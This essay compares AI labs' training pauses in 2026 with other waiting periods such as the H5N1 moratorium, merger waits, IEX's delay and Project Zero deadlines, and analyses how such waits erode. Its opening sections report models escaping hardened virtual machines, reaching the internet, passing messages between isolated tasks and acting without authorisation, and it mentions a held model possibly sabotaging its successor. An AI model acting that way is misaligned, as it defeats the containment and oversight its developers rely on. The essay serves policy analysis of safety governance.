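OpenAI's second pause was wider than the first, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. To end it, the company required staff to validate their repairs and finish another round of simulated attacks. OpenAI would not resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. The public learned of it on 25 September, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended.

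OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used the eleven days. It built offline training environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet, and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Eleven days may not have been enough to find every such gap, but OpenAI can point to specific faults it found and repaired.

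Rival laboratories didn't join this pause either. Altman had told staff earlier in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories, but Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. The government wasn't going to impose a pause on everyone. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying the US would not be "putting on brakes".

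OpenAI told Condon's agency that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Two of its decisions that month came closer to a regular check. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no accident involving the model had forced it to. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

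The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and was still working on a framework. If OpenAI adopts the requirement, people will have to approve a run in advance instead of halting it after something goes wrong.

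### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November 2026 to January 2027, was planned, unlike OpenAI's September pause. Amodei stressed this difference (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said the purpose was to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of its alignment work. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects that included alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Over six weeks, that amounts to at least eleven person-years of work.

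The delay lasts at least six weeks and has no maximum, since Anthropic may extend it in January, Reuters reported. It exempts models that customers already use. Rivals do not have to wait, and nobody outside Anthropic can force the company to extend the delay or say what would count as enough progress. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage against competitors.

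### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The wild virus has killed about half the people known to have caught it, and ferrets catch flu much as people do. An American biosecurity board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

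On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced in those journals that they would stop such experiments for sixty days to give governments and the public time to discuss the work. No laboratory had had an accident. The researchers would keep testing how easily viruses found in nature could spread, because public health depended on it.

Sixty days was far too short for that, and the researchers extended the pause while governments wrote safety rules. They ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, but only for countries that had settled their rules. Scientists with American funding had to wait a little longer.

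Nobody could fine a scientist for breaking the moratorium. But most of the groups able to do the work had signed it, so a laboratory that waited didn't fall much behind others, and public funders could have refused money to anyone who went ahead. The pause also covered only new experiments, so both of the disputed papers could still appear during it, in May and June 2012, after the biosecurity board had changed its mind about revised versions.

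The American government imposed a second pause in October 2014, withholding new funding from experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It allowed exceptions for work it considered urgent, and the pause lasted until December 2017. Both pauses are encouraging evidence that a waiting period can last, but the researchers were competing for publications and grants, and a laboratory with investors has much more to lose from a year's delay.

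### Thirty days before a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and then usually to wait thirty days before completing it. The wait is fifteen days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders. In about 2% of cases, the agencies ask for more information in a "second request", and the companies generally can't close until thirty days after they have supplied it. If the agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead when the time runs out, as at Sharkey's level 4.

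The rule applies to every company whose deal is large enough, and companies that ignore it face fines of more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of parts of the target's business before the wait ended. That was about 0.4% of the $1.4 billion price, so a company in a hurry might choose to pay the fine. Few do, perhaps because the agencies can also sue to block or undo the merger.

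Companies can ask for early termination, which ends the wait as soon as the agencies see no problem. The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021, calling the suspension temporary, and didn't restore it until February 2025. The rule was therefore stricter during those four years than it had been before.

In 2000 Congress did weaken the rule in another way, by exempting many of the mergers it had been meant to catch. It kept the thirty-day wait but raised the size at which a deal needs notification from $15 million to $50 million, with later adjustments for economic growth. The number of notified deals fell from almost 5,000 in 2000 to about 1,200 in 2002, though part of that drop came from the end of the dot-com boom. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and that mergers between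 competitors became more common among them.

Then the agencies ran short of reviewers. In fiscal year 2021, companies notified them of 3,520 deals, more than twice as many as the year before, but the waiting period stayed at thirty days. In August 2021 the FTC began sending letters to some merging companies, warning that its investigation was still open and that they would complete the merger at their own risk. The FTC could do this because a merger can be reversed, though with difficulty. A laboratory whose reviewers run out of time can't rely on reversing the decision later when the model it is holding might sabotage its successor.

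### A third of a millisecond

The stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. Traders with faster connections can see a price change on one exchange before another exchange has caught up. The delay gives IEX's computers time to adjust certain resting orders to the new price before a fast trader can take advantage of the old one. It works only because those adjustments are exempt from it.

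The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016, and IEX has kept its delay ever since. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a delay of the same length in July 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Neither exchange had suffered an incident. Both delays were part of a business plan, and most of the exchanges' rivals had no delay.

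A 350-microsecond delay is too short for human review, so these exchanges are evidence only about whether a delay can survive competition. IEX built its business around investors who wanted protection from faster traders, and the delay gave them a reason to choose it. NYSE American had to add its delay to an existing market, and its owner could offer customers faster alternatives. This is a plausible explanation for their different outcomes, but the two exchanges also differ in many other ways. Still, IEX has kept its delay for more than ten years although its main rivals don't have one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always eliminates such rules.

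An AI company might similarly attract customers who prefer models that somebody has examined for a while. But that gives the company no reason to make its own researchers wait to use them, because customers can't see that wait and gain little from it directly.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Since it started in 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given the software's makers ninety days to repair each flaw. It then publishes the details, whether or not a fix exists. The team must keep quiet during the wait, while the deadline puts pressure on the makers, who can't extend it themselves. The deadline also applies to Google's own products.

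Project Zero defined its exceptions in advance. It allows an extra fourteen days if a fix is about to come out, and shortens the period to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The team has kept the ninety-day period but changed other details. In 2021 it began waiting thirty days after a timely fix before publishing, so that people could install the fix. In July 2025 it began announcing within a week that it had reported a flaw in a particular product, without describing the flaw. The makers became faster at repairing flaws, taking 52 days on average in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier.

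The norm depends on the people who maintain the software being able to get through the reports in time. A team of volunteers that can repair two flaws a week can deal with about 26 in ninety days. If an AI model sends them 100 in one afternoon, they have almost a year's work to do in those ninety days. In November 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, complained publicly that Google was sending them flaws found by AI without repairs. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended their rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor reports written with AI.

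OpenAI responded to such problems by giving up a fixed waiting period. In June 2025 it announced that it would leave the timetable open by default for flaws its systems find in other people's software, partly because it expected AI to find many more of them. The volume of reports is a reason for a longer wait, and maintainers may welcome the change, but an open timetable gives a slow company no reason to hurry. Faster discovery is also a reason for a shorter wait, because attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. Reports can also leak, as the PHP flaws did in October.

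### Four kinds of erosion

These cases include all four ways a wait can weaken. An outsider would need a different figure to notice each one.

| Kind of erosion | Example | What an outsider would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | OpenAI's tests before release | Days between finishing a model and using it |
| Exemption | Mergers below the size Congress set in 2000 | Share of all cases that have to wait |
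| Redefinition | OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards | Changes to the definitions, with dates |
| Approval without examination | Mergers that closed in 2021 before the FTC had finished | Hours of review per case, and planted faults that reviewers catch |

Shortening is the easiest to see, especially when a rule sets a fixed number of days. OpenAI had never published a minimum testing time, so journalists had to rely on unnamed testers to discover that it had shortened its tests. Anyone who learned that Anthropic had used a model on the tenth day after training would know that it had broken its fourteen-day rule.

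Exemption and redefinition can reduce the number of cases a waiting period covers without changing its length. Congress raised the merger threshold publicly, but a company can exempt a case without announcing it, by deciding that the rule doesn't apply. According to Lotz, Anthropic's fourteen days apply to each model that "advances the frontier", and for now Anthropic decides which models do. If it finished six models in a year and found that only two advanced the frontier, it could wait fourteen days for each of those two, start using the other four immediately, and still keep its promise.

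The fourth kind is the hardest to detect because the record of dates can be perfect even if no one reviewed anything. Automated research also makes this kind the most likely, because reviewers may not keep up. No published account of an AI pause gives the number of hours people spent examining the models on hold.

NYSE American removed its delay and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Both did so publicly, so anyone who had relied on them could respond. If a laboratory instead keeps its waiting period but exempts one model after another, it may go on getting credit for a rule that no longer has any effect.

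### What the lasting waits have in common

| Wait | What prompted it | Did rivals wait too? | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing time | Custom | No | OpenAI | Fell from six months to days by April 2025, then partly recovered |
| OpenAI's August pause | An incident and a new capability | No | OpenAI | Ended after two weeks, with one large run still on hold |
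| OpenAI's September pause | An incident | No | OpenAI | Ended after eleven days |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A plan | No | Anthropic | Due to last until at least January 2027 |
| H5N1 moratorium | Public controversy | Most of them | The signatories and their funders | Lasted a year instead of sixty days |
| Merger notification | A law | Yes | Federal agencies and courts | In force for decades, but for fewer deals since 2001 |
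| IEX's delay | A business plan | No | IEX | Still in use |
| NYSE American's delay | A business plan | No | NYSE American | Dropped after about two years |
| Ninety-day disclosure | A policy | Yes | The finder, by publishing | Ninety days since 2014, under strain from AI |

OpenAI's two pauses don't fit well among either the successes or the failures. A pause after an incident is supposed to end when people have repaired the fault, so its length is a poor measure of whether it lasted. An incident also makes waiting easier to defend, because staff can see what went wrong, investors have a bigger loss to fear, and the company knows what to repair. A standing rule has to stay in force through months when there are no incidents and every held model looks harmless. The fourteen-day experiment hasn't run long enough for anyone to know whether it would.

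In most of the waits that lasted, the people who would gain by bending the rule couldn't do so by themselves. Merging companies can't shorten the thirty days, a software company can't extend the ninety days, and a fast trader can't get around the coil. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, could give testers less time without anyone's agreement. The flu researchers' moratorium is the exception among the waits that lasted, because they imposed it on themselves, but they had all signed it together, so ending it early would have taken either the group's agreement or a public breach.

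Applying the same wait to all competitors also helped waiting periods last, though IEX's lasted without this. A company that has to wait thirty days before a merger knows its competitors would have to as well. The flu researchers came close to equal treatment by getting most of the field to sign. For AI, only a law or an agreement among the laboratories could ensure it, and the antitrust lawsuit suggests that a law would be safer.

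The lasting rules also had exceptions for urgent cases that didn't depend on anyone's general sense of urgency. Project Zero shortens its deadline to seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, which people can check. Before their pause began, the flu researchers named the work that would continue. OpenAI's clause about rivals also depends on an event, but OpenAI itself judges whether the event has happened and how far to relax its requirements, so the clause restrains it much less.

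Most of these waits also caused little disruption. Thirty days is a small part of the time it takes to negotiate and complete a large merger, and IEX's customers hardly notice a third of a millisecond. This may do more to explain why the waits lasted than any detail of the rules. By this standard, a fourteen-day wait is still fairly minor for a laboratory that finishes a model every two months. Faster research would make the same wait more disruptive, and a rule that had lasted until then might not survive.

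This evidence falls far short of proof. The comparison cases are familiar because they lasted or failed in public. Many other delays must have disappeared unrecorded, and some of those probably had outside enforcement and sensible exceptions too. Even if the four lasting waits were a random sample, a feature found in three of them could belong to as few as a quarter of all lasting waits, at the usual 95% confidence level. The features also tend to occur together. A law usually brings equal treatment, fines and an agency, so we can't tell from a handful of cases which of these made a wait last.

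The AI cases are also too recent to settle much. They all come from two companies, and the pauses and delays all date from the second half of 2026, when incidents and public alarm made caution unusually popular. Still, the cases count against the strongest version of the erosion claim, because both companies slowed down at least briefly while their rivals did not.

Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than the delay so far. If the company starts the run on schedule, it could publish what it had hoped to achieve in the extra six weeks and what it achieved. Without that information, outsiders would have no way to tell whether the company began the run because the safety work was ready or because the scheduled date had arrived.
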